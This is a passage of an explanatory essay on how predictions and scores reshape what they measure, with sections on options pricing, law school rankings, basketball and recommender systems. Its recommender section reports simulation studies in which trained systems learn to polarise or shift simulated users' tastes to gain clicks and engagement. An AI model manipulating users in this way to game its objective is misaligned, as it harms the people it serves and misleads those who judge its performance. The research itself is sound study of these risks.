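Here *z*(*u*) is user *u*'s current data, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what the same data would be after the change. A platform with no performative power can only learn from the data, because nothing it does will shift them, while one with a lot of power may gain by steering users.

Because *P* is a maximum, the measured effect of any single change gives a lower limit on it. For example, *Performative Power* cites an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advert from the second position to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks each time the page appeared. This was a 21% increase on the second position's average of about 0.023 clicks. The calculation assumes that one user's clicks do not affect another's, which is reasonable over a short period.

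Mendler-Dünner and other colleagues later measured the effect directly in a randomised experiment, using a browser extension to test how a search result's position affects clicks. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary, consistently moving results down could distort traffic at the first position by as much as 66%.

The researchers then considered what this might mean for a website that competes with one of Google's own services. Suppose 80% of its visits from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those occur while it is one of the top two results. Suppose also that the effect is a fifth smaller in second place, and apply this smaller effect to both places to be cautious. Google could then influence

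0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's visits from search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a conservative lower bound, but it depends on assumed traffic shares and on the largest effect in the experiment, so it is better read as an illustration. The experiment itself is good evidence that a search engine can redirect clicks. It does not show that users came to believe or want anything different, or that the pages they visited instead were worse.

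In a simple model, competition reduces performative power. A monopoly has the most power, and two companies that offer perfect substitutes have none, since users of either can switch to the other without losing anything. Few real services are perfect substitutes. The model also implies that a company gains power when it can tailor its predictions to each person.

### Slow, mistrustful and varied people

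In the basic theory, people's response depends only on the current model, and they respond fully before the institution collects new data. Suppose festival-goers adjust only halfway in the first year. If the organiser raises her forecast from about 13,330 to 20,000 for one year, about 14,170 people will come instead of 15,000. She will conclude that people respond half as strongly as they eventually do.

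Some later versions of the theory let the population adjust gradually, but people can change much more slowly than the model does. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that a developer can update an AI system in days, while habits, skills and laws take weeks to years to change. An institution that retrains its model every day may be fitting it to people's incomplete responses to several earlier models.

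People also remember failed forecasts. If a festival announces 20,000 visitors and gets 15,000, fewer people may believe its next announcement, so the forecast that minimises the shortened loss may stop working once people have seen it fail. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite one extension in which an institution loses people's trust when its predictions are inaccurate. Trivedi and colleagues claim more broadly that the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the faster people will adapt and destroy the pattern. They make this claim in a position paper and not from an experiment, but poker players who exploited opponents' excessive folding had much the same experience.

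Trivedi and colleagues also emphasise that a society can often settle into any of several arrangements, some much better than others. The convergence theorem does not help to choose between them, because its condition allows only one stable point. Suppose people come to the festival only if they expect a good crowd. Attendance might then settle at 5,000 or at 30,000, depending on the first forecast. This can happen only if attendance at some point rises by at least one person for each extra person in the forecast, which the condition rules out.

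Averages can also hide differences between people. Attendance might average 15,000 even though the high forecast attracted teenagers and drove away families. The distribution map can represent this in principle, since it covers the whole population and not just the average, but someone has to record who came.

In this framework, *D*(θ) describes what happens after an institution deploys some model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework therefore cannot define the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none. Forecasting zero visitors to a festival, for example, is different from publishing no forecast. The framework also deals only with a model's predictions, so it does not cover people who adopt the theory behind a model, as traders did with a formula for pricing options.

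### Whether people are better off

With a complete distribution map, an institution could predict how each model would change the population, but not whether people would be better off. The loss ranks the possible results by what the institution has chosen to measure. If it measures accuracy, the ranking can favour worse outcomes for people. The hospital model that predicts deaths looks more accurate if doctors withdraw treatment and the patients die. The readmission model and the school districts' graduation forecasts look less accurate if the help given to patients and students works.

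Perdomo notes that the same mathematics works for losses that reward a particular outcome, so a hospital could choose a loss that favours the model whose use leads to the fewest deaths. This would be better than rewarding accuracy alone, but the hospital would still have to decide how to weigh deaths against suffering or cost.

People also disagree about whether institutions should steer at all. Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. One treats a model's influence as a possible benefit, and the other tries to counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory. A forecaster who shapes her forecasts to produce good results may lose her credibility, as the festival organiser would if people learned why she was announcing 20,000. If she instead always cancels out her influence, she gives up the chance to help.

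A default reduces the lender's profit and makes the borrower poorer, but the loss function in a lender's model usually counts only the lost profit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research on lenders that must also satisfy common statistical definitions of fairness, such as approving the same proportion of creditworthy applicants from each group. If this leads to more loans that people cannot repay, a disadvantaged group may end up no better off in the long run than under a lender that only maximised profit. To find out, a researcher would have to track borrowers' finances after the loan as well as the model's accuracy.

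## Formulas, rankings and statistics that people come to fit

In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options, a kind of financial contract. Within a few years, traders in Chicago were using printed sheets of its results, and market prices had moved closer to those the formula gave. The formula had changed the prices it described, even though it wasn't a model trained on data. American law schools and basketball teams have also adapted to simple numbers, with very different results.

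### What an option should cost

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price on or before a given date. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 next month. An option to buy it next month for $105 will then be worth $15 if the share rises and nothing if it falls.

One way to price this option is to estimate how likely the share is to rise. Several economists tried something similar in the 1960s. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003) that their formulas needed quantities that nobody could measure well, such as the share's expected return or investors' attitudes to risk.

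Black and Scholes avoided the problem by combining the option with the share. Suppose a trader sells the option and buys half a share. If the share rises, her half is worth $60 and she owes the option's holder $15, which leaves $45. If it falls, her half is worth $45 and she owes nothing. She has $45 either way, so if we ignore interest, her position must be worth $45 today. Half a share costs $50, so the option is worth $5. If people were paying $7 for it, she could spend $43 to receive a certain $45. Other traders would do the same and push the option's price down. Making a nearly riskless profit from a price discrepancy in this way is called arbitrage.

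Real shares can move to many different prices, so the trader would have to keep adjusting the number of shares she holds. The economist Robert C. Merton showed that if she could do this continuously, she would remove all the risk, and her position could then earn only the interest on a riskless loan. For the simplest call options, this leads to the Black-Scholes-Merton formula:

*C* = *S* × *N*(*d*₁) − *K* × e^(−*rT*) × *N*(*d*₂)

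*d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*)

*d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*

*C* is the price of the option, *S* the current share price, *K* the price at which the holder can buy, *T* the time left in years, and *r* the riskless interest rate. *N* is the probability that a variable with a standard bell-curve distribution falls below the value in brackets. The last input, σ, is the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates over a year.

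With *S* and *K* both at $100, three months left and no interest, the option costs $3.99 if volatility is 20% and $7.97 if it is 40%. The formula does not use the chance that the share will rise. Traders can look up every input except volatility, which they have to estimate.

### From printed sheets to market prices

When Black and Scholes tested the formula on a New York broker's records, it matched prices only approximately, and sellers generally got higher prices than it predicted. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options market, opened in 1973. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices there were even further from the formula than those in New York. But by the second half of the 1970s, MacKenzie reports, the discrepancies in Chicago had become too small to matter economically.

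One reason was that traders had begun to use the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options that were cheap or expensive compared with others on the same share. They could also run the formula backwards to work out what volatility would produce an option's market price. This is called the implied volatility. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, because the share can have only one volatility.

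If one option has an implied volatility of 20% and another 25%, a trader who trusts the formula will buy the first and sell the second, a practice called spreading. As more traders do this, the first option's price rises, the second's falls, and the gap in implied volatility narrows. The economist Mark Rubinstein, who ran the most thorough early tests of the formula, was looking for this kind of gap, so these traders were removing evidence against the formula.

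The formula also assumed that trading costs nothing and that anyone can borrow freely to buy shares. Neither was close to true in 1973. Commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation T banned investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Options dealers later won an exemption, provided they held close to the number of shares calculated from the theory, so the theory helped to make its assumption about borrowing true for them.

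The formula also made options more respectable. Many Americans had regarded them as gambling, but the Chicago exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that after the formula was established, he never again heard them called that. He thought this had helped the exchange thrive, though he acknowledged that it was only his judgement.

Variation in recorded prices limits how precisely anyone can measure the fit. Rubinstein found one case in which Polaroid's shares stayed at $37.50 while the same option sold for $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. Any formula that gives a single price must miss at least one of these by 12.5 cents, or nearly 4%. Rubinstein used weighted averages and left out trades near the start and end of the day, when he thought prices were artificial. These choices were reasonable, but they removed some of the most frantic trading.

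### Did the formula make itself true?

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, distinguishes several senses in which an economic model can be performative. In the weakest sense, people in the market merely use it. In a stronger sense, their use of it affects what happens. In the strongest sense, which he calls Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the market more like the model. In the opposite case, counterperformativity, using the model makes it less accurate.

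The distinction helps answer an objection from another sociologist, Healy (2006), who points out in *MacKenzie's Engine* that an options exchange exists only because people act in certain ways, whereas Halley's Comet would continue without us. If this were enough to make economics performative, any social practice would be performative too, and the claim would not be very interesting. The Barnesian claim is more demanding because prices must have moved towards the formula as a result of people using it.

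MacKenzie does not think traders could have made just any formula come true. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that halved every price. A trader could then have bought the $5 option above for $2.50 and sold half a borrowed share for $50, leaving her with $47.50. Closing the position next month would cost her $45 whether the share rose or fell, so she would be sure to gain $2.50. Whoever sold at the wrong price would keep losing money and eventually stop trusting the formula.

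This leaves room for a simpler explanation, that the formula was correct all along and the market gradually became efficient enough to reflect it. Some support comes from the mathematician Edward Thorp, who had taken a different route to a formula that differed from Black and Scholes's in only one minor respect, and was trading with it by 1967. If people could reach nearly the same formula independently, its success probably owed something to its merits and not only to its fame.

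MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, reject this explanation. They argue that the theory succeeded because traders used it in arbitrage and because the market changed to suit its assumptions, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed. MacKenzie's main evidence against the efficiency explanation is that the formula fitted much worse after 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by about 20%. Options that protect investors against a large fall became more expensive relative to other options, a pattern known as the volatility skew, and they were still more expensive when MacKenzie published his book almost two decades later. If traders had discovered the right way to price options, it is hard to see why they would have abandoned it.

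Defenders of the efficiency explanation could reply that traders learned from the 1987 crash that large falls were more likely than they had thought. The formula assumes that share prices move in many small steps and that very large moves are extremely rare. For an index with a volatility of 20% a year, a one-day fall of 20% is about 18 standard deviations from the average, so under the formula it should never happen. Traders who had just seen it happen had good reason to charge more for protection. On this view, the market was efficient both before and after the crash.

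The crash therefore shows that the formula was not a permanent truth about option prices, but it doesn't show why prices fitted so well in the 1970s. The practice of spreading is better evidence on that question, because we know that traders used the sheets in a way that would narrow the gaps. Nobody can tell how far the gaps would have narrowed without the sheets. *On Performativity* (2017) disputes that the formula ever became self-fulfilling, and MacKenzie himself says comparing prices before and after a model's adoption cannot prove that the model caused the change.

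Use of the theory may also have contributed to the crash. In the 1980s many large investors used portfolio insurance, an application of option theory in which they sold shares as the market fell. It was meant to stop the value of their shares from falling below a set floor. The theory assumes that an investor can sell without affecting the price, which is reasonable for one investor but not for many large ones selling together. If their selling made the crash substantially worse, this would be a case of counterperformativity, because using the theory had destroyed the conditions in which it worked. MacKenzie concludes, however, that it seems impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance contributed.

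### Law schools and their rankings

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has published annual rankings of American law schools since about 1990. For many years, its formula combined surveys of schools' reputations with figures such as students' admission-test scores, the proportion of graduates with jobs, and spending per student. There is no agreed way to measure a law school's quality, so the magazine had to choose what to count and how much weight to give each measure.

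The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland studied how schools responded and reported their findings in *Fear of Falling* (2007), written for the Law School Admission Council, which runs the admission test. According to the Obermann Center (2013) at the University of Iowa, they conducted about 170 interviews with people involved in legal education across the country, and found schools changing their services, scholarships and even missions.

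Schools gave more weight to test scores in admissions because the median score of the entering class counted towards the ranking. Some admitted applicants with lower scores to part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of the median until 2009. They also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to those with high scores. Others spent heavily on brochures for the academics and lawyers who filled in the reputation surveys.

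The job figures were especially easy to improve. For years a graduate with any job, even one in a coffee shop, counted as employed, so some schools hired their own unemployed graduates for short periods around the date of the count. A few schools lied, and in 2012 the American Bar Association fined the University of Illinois $250,000 because its law school had reported false test scores and grades.

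We can't tell from interviews how many schools did each of these things. But administrators have little reason to invent stories of their own manipulation, so their accounts are good evidence that it happened. The accounts are weaker evidence of how it affected students, because a school could have recruited people with higher scores and spent more on each of them without teaching them any better or worse.

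Espeland and Sauder attribute the changes to two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If a school rises in the rankings, perhaps because of a trivial difference in its figures, better-qualified applicants choose it, and their test scores help keep it there. Lawyers who know little about the school may also rate its reputation higher because they have seen its rank. Data on American law schools from 1996 to 2003 support at least part of this account. Rankings significantly affected the decisions of both applicants and schools, and for some schools the resulting changes in the student body affected later rankings.

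How much this matters depends on how strongly people respond. Suppose each point of one school's lead over another attracts students who add half a point to its lead the following year. A lasting one-point difference in quality will eventually produce a two-point lead (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), but a one-point lead from a single lucky year will shrink to half a point, then a quarter, and soon disappear. Luck can create a lasting difference only if the response is about twice as strong, or if people treat a threshold, such as the top 50, as especially important.

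The second mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. Chicago's grain merchants did this in the nineteenth century. Farmers had shipped wheat in sacks that identified the owner, but merchants began mixing it by grade in huge bins. Inspectors might class one delivery as "No. 1 white winter wheat" and a dirtier one as No. 2. As MacKenzie explains, people could then buy and sell wheat that nobody had harvested yet, because one bushel of a grade was as good as another.

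Law schools differ in more important ways than bins of wheat. One might train lawyers for poor local communities, another might specialise in commercial law, and a third might teach people with full-time jobs in the evenings. A ranking reduces these differences to a single quantity. If it does not count the first school's work with local communities, the school ranks lower for doing that work and comes under pressure to give it up. *Rankings and Diversity* also reports administrators' and faculty members' concerns about the effect on diversity. Admitting more applicants from groups with lower average test scores could hurt a school's rank, even if the school believes that many of them would make good lawyers.

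The option traders lost money if they followed a bad formula for long, but a law school could benefit from following a bad ranking, because applicants, donors and employers looked at it too. This makes the loop much harder to correct from within, since everyone at the school might think the ranking formula foolish and still have a good reason to follow it.

### The three-point shot

In professional basketball, a basket from beyond a curved line is worth three points and one from inside it is worth two. The longest two-point shots are almost as difficult as three-pointers. If players make 40% of their long twos and 36% of their threes, the expected points per shot are:

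long two: 0.40 × 2 = 0.80

three: 0.36 × 3 = 1.08

A player would have to make 54% of his long twos to match the three. Almost nobody can do this, so a team that replaces ten long twos a game with threes should gain nearly three points. This calculation leaves out fouls and rebounds.

The National Basketball Association (NBA) introduced the three-point line in 1979, but teams were slow to take full advantage of it. The table compares league averages in two seasons.

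| | 2009–10 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point attempts per team per game | 18 | 38 |
| Threes as a share of all shots | 22% | 42% |
| Accuracy on threes | 36% | 36% |
| Accuracy on all twos | 49% | 54–55% |
| Expected points per three | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Expected points per two | 0.98 | 1.09 |

Teams more than doubled their three-point attempts without becoming less accurate. Better shooting practice may have offset the effect of taking harder shots against defenders who expected them. Accuracy on twos rose, largely because teams gave up long twos and kept the shots close to the basket. Defenders who move out to guard the three-point line also leave more space near the basket. By 2024–25 the average two was worth as much as the average three, so there was no longer a simple case for replacing twos with threes, although long twos were still a poor choice.

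As in poker, the teams that changed first gained an advantage, which faded as others caught up. But points per shot has not become a misleading statistic, because a team can raise it only by scoring more per shot on average, and points decide games.

Individual results are consistent with this but depend a lot on luck. In 2017–18 the Houston Rockets became the first team to take more threes than twos over a season. They won 65 of their 82 games, the most in the league, then missed 27 threes in a row in the deciding game of a play-off series and lost. The Boston Celtics attempted more threes than any other team in 2023–24 and won the championship.

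The usual complaint from fans and former players, many of whom share it, is that teams now play too much alike and the game has lost the variety of shots they used to enjoy. The long two, once a speciality of stars such as Michael Jordan, has become rare. Spectators want an entertaining game as well as a winning team, and expected points do not measure entertainment.

There is no good measure of how many people enjoy the game less. Some commentators blamed threes when television audiences fell early in the 2024–25 season, but audiences for traditional television had been falling for years. In 2024 the NBA agreed broadcasting contracts worth about $76 billion over 11 years, which suggests broadcasters did not expect most viewers to leave. But broadcasters were competing for a limited supply of live sport and might have paid as much for a duller version of it. Like the complaint of professionals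 who thought solvers had spoiled poker, this one could be right even if the business is doing well.

### When the score becomes the goal

A coach who tells his players to take more threes presumably remembers that the purpose is to win, but people sometimes forget what a measure is for. Suppose a company wants satisfied customers and measures satisfaction with a survey. A manager may begin to treat the score as if it were satisfaction itself, and choose whatever raises it even when that annoys customers. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler called this surrogation in 2012.

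Their experiments distinguish this tendency from ordinary greed. People who received a bonus for a high score were more likely to treat the score as the strategy, but the tendency persisted without the bonus, and even when pursuing the score cost participants money. The bonus strengthened the tendency less when it was based on several measures instead of one. In a later experiment, people who had helped choose the strategy were less likely to confuse it with the measure, but taking part in the discussion without helping to make the choice did not seem to help.

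Jeremiah Bentley's experiments suggest one way the confusion arises. Participants paid according to a measure distorted their decisions to raise it. They then came to believe that the measure had more influence on the real outcome, possibly because this belief made their behaviour easier to justify to themselves. When Bentley let participants explain their decisions in writing, they distorted them less and were less likely to confuse the measure with the goal.

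Surrogation does not require pay, however. Tayler and other colleagues found in 2021 that showing managers a measure could cause it, even after the managers were told that the measure was no more important than the others. This is good evidence that the effect is separate from the pressure described by Campbell's law. But participants in the experiments made decisions over a short time, for an organisation and a strategy they may not have cared much about, so the results do not show how long the confusion would last in someone who sees real customers every day.

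People can also easily mistake other behaviour for surrogation. Tayler and a colleague use surrogation to explain the scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank that wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured them by the number of products each customer had. Employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Senior managers may well have confused the number of accounts with good relationships, but these employees surely did not, since they knew the customers had never asked for the accounts. They were trying to meet their sales targets and keep their jobs.

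Nguyen's idea of value capture goes further because it concerns what people want, not just what they believe. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. An institution presents her with a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she comes to base her decisions mainly on that. In one of his examples, law school applicants once had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be in order to choose a school. With rankings, an applicant can aim for the highest-ranked school that will accept her, and may never work out what she wants.

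An applicant whose values had been captured might accept evidence that the ranking was a poor guide to legal education and still want the higher rank. In surrogation, she would only have mistaken rank for quality, so the same evidence would change her mind. Espeland and Sauder's work suggests how value capture could happen to whole institutions. They write that rankings work through "both coercive and seductive means" (quoted in Inside Higher Ed). A dean may start pursuing a better rank because she fears losing students, and end up proud of it for its own sake.

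Nobody seems to have measured value capture as directly as the accounting researchers measured surrogation. A researcher would have to record what people wanted before they encountered a score, then follow them for years. Even then, it would be hard to distinguish capture from an ordinary change of mind. For example, an applicant who comes to care about prestige may have learned that prestige helps lawyers get the work she wants.

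Clear scores also have benefits that vaguer values lack. They let people who have never met coordinate, as wheat grades did for Chicago's merchants. Executives may even want some surrogation. In a study based on 27 managers, executives designed displays of performance measures so that the managers below them would treat the measures as the strategy. The managers thought that measures tailored to their work improved performance. The opinions of so few people are weak evidence that performance did improve, but a warehouse supervisor may do better with a target for late deliveries than with an instruction to delight customers.

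A stricter score can also reveal failures that a lenient one hides. About 86% of the Americans who graduated from law school in 2011 and whose employment status was known had some kind of job nine months later. When the American Bar Association required schools to report the kind of job, the figures showed that only about 55% of graduates had full-time, long-term work that required them to qualify as lawyers. Applicants considering large loans needed to know this, especially those with no lawyers in the family to warn them.

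Nguyen can accept all of this, because he objects to people adopting an institution's score as their own goal without adapting it to their lives. An applicant could use the job figures to avoid a school that would leave her in debt and unemployed, then choose among the rest according to the kind of law she wants to practise. This becomes harder if employers also judge her by her school's rank, since she may then have to care about the rank whatever she values.

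## Recommender systems and the preferences they learn from

Everyone sees the same law school rankings, but a recommender system chooses posts, videos or products for each person, largely based on what she has done before. What she does next then helps to train the system.

### From predictions to a feed

To order a feed, the system predicts how the user would respond to each available item, for example whether she would click on it, how long she would watch it, or whether she would reply. The company combines these predictions into a score. Suppose it uses

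score = probability of a like + 20 × probability of a reply

With a weight of 1 for a like and 20 for a reply, a friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. A political insult with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.64, so it ranks first. If the company gave likes and replies a weight of 1 each, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.11 to the insult's 0.07.

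People may open an app to relax, learn something or keep up with friends, but a company cannot easily measure whether they succeeded. It can measure engagement, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and replies, within seconds, so it uses engagement as a proxy for whether people got what they wanted.

Engagement data shows what people did but not why. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, so it will offer both an article about national politics, although only the first is likely to want it.

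The system's choices also affect the records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that predicting a visitor will like a video can be self-fulfilling, because the platform then displays the video prominently. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, but the system slightly overrates one and puts it at the top, where 10% of people click on it. Only 5% click on the other, further down. The next version will learn from these records that the first video is twice as popular.

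Engineers can correct for this if they know how much position matters. They can do much less about a video the system never shows, because nobody has had a chance to respond to it. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same problem at a bank, whose repayment records cover only the loans its earlier model led it to approve.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example that suggests the effect can be large. Engineers had been training a live video recommender on responses to videos that earlier versions had chosen. When they corrected for the difference between the old versions' choices and the new one's, the system nominated nearly three times as many videos from outside the historically top ranks. Before the correction, it had apparently been repeating many of the earlier versions' choices.

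### Better predictions or more predictable people

A recommender may be able to make its users easier to predict, whereas a poker solver cannot make poker easier to solve. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by steering them. A performative optimum, meaning a model that predicts best once its own effect on users is counted, may involve both.

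A site that promotes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive away moderates, leaving a more uniform audience. Recommendations may also change individual users. Seeing a false news story, for example, can make people more likely to believe it, and perhaps more interested in similar stories.

Whether a system learns to exploit these possibilities depends on how engineers train it. If they reward it only for predicting the next click, it gets no credit for making later clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this protection is with a simple game, in which a program chooses in each round to cooperate or defect. Its reward is

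(1 if it cooperated last round) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

Defecting earns the program half a point more in the current round but one point less in the next. A program that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. The researchers rewarded the program only for the current round, so they wanted it to defect, and with basic training it did.

They then trained many copies at once, and at regular intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. When the population was large, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each one's own training still counted only the current round. Programs that happened to cooperate had higher scores at each replacement, so they were more likely to be copied. Even without a population, programs trained with Q-learning, a common learning method, went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three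 of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that showing someone an article increases her interest in its topic, and that people use the site more if its top article interests them. They trained a small neural network to predict clicks, with and without selection from a population of 20, and repeated the comparison 20 times. With selection, accuracy improved faster, and the users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience.

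The readers were simulated, and the researchers stress that they built the changes in users into the simulation. They found that a different training method changed users more, even though the measure of success stayed the same. The extra change appeared only in systems more than 60% accurate, which suggests that testing a weak system may reveal little about what a better one will do. The same problem could arise wherever a system learns from human feedback, including a chatbot trained on users' ratings.

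### Learning to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender system exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This definition excludes accidental influence, which any recommendation might have.

Their simulated recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. One of the five simulated users is strongly left-wing and begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The crucial assumption is that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%.

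A recommender system can get more clicks by planning several articles ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article this user is shown multiplies her chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.1. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would bring about 12 clicks. Showing her seven right-wing articles first would bring less than one click, but would raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 75%. The other 23 articles would then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of 18. A system that counted only the next click would never start with an article that she has a 10% chance of opening.

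Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their system with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It learned a strategy with three phases. It showed a left-wing user left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed her views. It then showed her mainly right-wing articles until about halfway through, and mainly left-wing ones after that. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It gave the centrist what he already liked, since the simulation had no way to polarise him. It also used the three phases on simulated users who were not part of its training.

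All of this depends on the assumption about opposing articles, which has mixed support. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one field experiment in which content from the other party increased polarisation and another in which such content reduced it. If real people do not reliably react as the simulated ones did, a real recommender could not use this strategy.

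Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best record of clicks. It performed about as well as the trained system. They find this worrying because training repeatedly led to tampering when a less manipulative policy was almost as good. But it also means that, at least in this simulation, a company could avoid deliberate tampering with little loss in performance.

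### Satisfied by whose standard?

Users whose tastes have changed may be happy with their new feed, so *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared several standards for judging the same recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues represented a simulated user's tastes and each item as directions on a circle. The closer an item's direction is to the user's, the more she values it. Over time, users' tastes move towards those they expect the system to satisfy. Users whose tastes lie in some parts of the circle also choose less randomly, so a system can get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise total engagement over a longer period. The table shows how much the recommended items were worth to users by three standards.

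| Tastes used to judge the items | Short-horizon system | Long-horizon system |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement by moving nearly everyone's tastes towards one part of the circle. The items it showed people were worth almost nothing by their original tastes. The short-horizon system moved tastes in the same direction, though less far, so shortening the horizon would reduce the problem without removing it.

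A comparison based on engagement alone would favour the long-horizon system, because it would include only the first row. But users' original tastes are not obviously the right standard either, since tastes change anyway and few people would want a music service that kept them listening to what they liked at 15. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough proxy for how tastes would change without interference. This choice is debatable, because someone might be glad that a good recommender introduced her to jazz, even if she would never have found it at random. A low score in the second or third row is therefore a reason to investigate a change, but it does not prove that the change did harm.

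A company cannot observe people's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues tried to infer them. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users were offered and what they chose, to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed. The model ranked the systems correctly but underestimated the damage. It estimated that the long-horizon system's items were worth 1.28 by users' original tastes, when the actual value was −0.08. The researchers also trained a system with a penalty for shifting tastes, which reduced the shift but lost some engagement.

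They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. All three simulations have this limitation. In each, the researchers gave the system a way to influence its users, and the system learned to use it during training. That is a good reason to take the incentive seriously, but it doesn't show how easily a feed can change real people's preferences.

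### How far ahead real systems look

Several companies have tried to train recommenders on longer-term outcomes, partly because the short-term approach also has drawbacks for users. *RecoMind* (2025) explains that systems trained on immediate actions can produce repetitive, narrow feeds. It proposes training on satisfaction over a whole session (an unbroken period of use), but warns that changing an existing system this way is costly and risky.

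The video recommender with the corrected training data counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours and learned continuously from data less than a day old. A second correction, which accounted for showing several videos at once, increased watch time by 0.85%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the developers assumed that today's recommendations would affect the user's state tomorrow, but did not test whether this effect caused the gain. The gain may have come from choosing better videos instead.

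*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a more recent system that was slightly worse than simpler ones at predicting what users had actually chosen, but achieved the highest estimated value over a whole session. We would expect this from a system that optimises for more than the next click, whether it serves users better or steers them. The estimates relied on a model of users' feedback, so we cannot tell from them which it did.

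A recommender trained to optimise results over a few hours has an incentive to influence what someone watches this evening, but not to spend months changing her politics. However, a company might also compare several versions of its recommender and keep whichever retained the most users over six months. This could favour versions that change users over months, much as selection favoured cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' game, even if no version was trained to optimise over such a long period.

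### People who train their own feeds

Many users know that a system is learning from them, and some change their behaviour because of it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment with music recommendations. The researchers gave participants different information about how the algorithm worked and whether they would later receive personalised recommendations. Participants' behaviour differed significantly depending on what they had been told. In a survey afterwards, they also explained how and why they adapted their behaviour on the platforms they normally used.

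Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, a possibility the paper discusses. But since the information changed only what participants believed about the algorithm, the experiment is good evidence that such beliefs can affect what people click.

Engagement is harder to interpret when people click strategically to shape their feeds. Suppose someone enjoys celebrity gossip but never opens it because she doesn't want a feed full of it. The system will wrongly predict that gossip doesn't interest her. But this error may give her the feed she would choose on reflection, so her clicks could be a better guide to her goals than if she had clicked on whatever she enjoyed.

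*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) analyses a similar defence mathematically. In its model, users sometimes ignore recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting too far. Under some conditions, they prefer an approach that adapts to this drift over a fixed one, even though they consume less content. The result depends on people noticing the drift, which may be difficult when it is slow.

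Publishers and politicians have more at stake than ordinary users, since they can lose income or votes when the ranking changes. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that provoked comments and reshares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing internal company documents, that some European political parties had told Facebook they were posting more negative material as a result. A party might blame an algorithm to excuse its own choices, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of posts before and after the change. But the parties' explanation is plausible, and it resembles how law schools responded when a magazine began to rank them.

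If publishers adapt to what the system has rewarded, the feed can change even for someone who never clicks strategically and whose tastes stay the same, because the system can only choose from what publishers post.

### Experiments on real feeds

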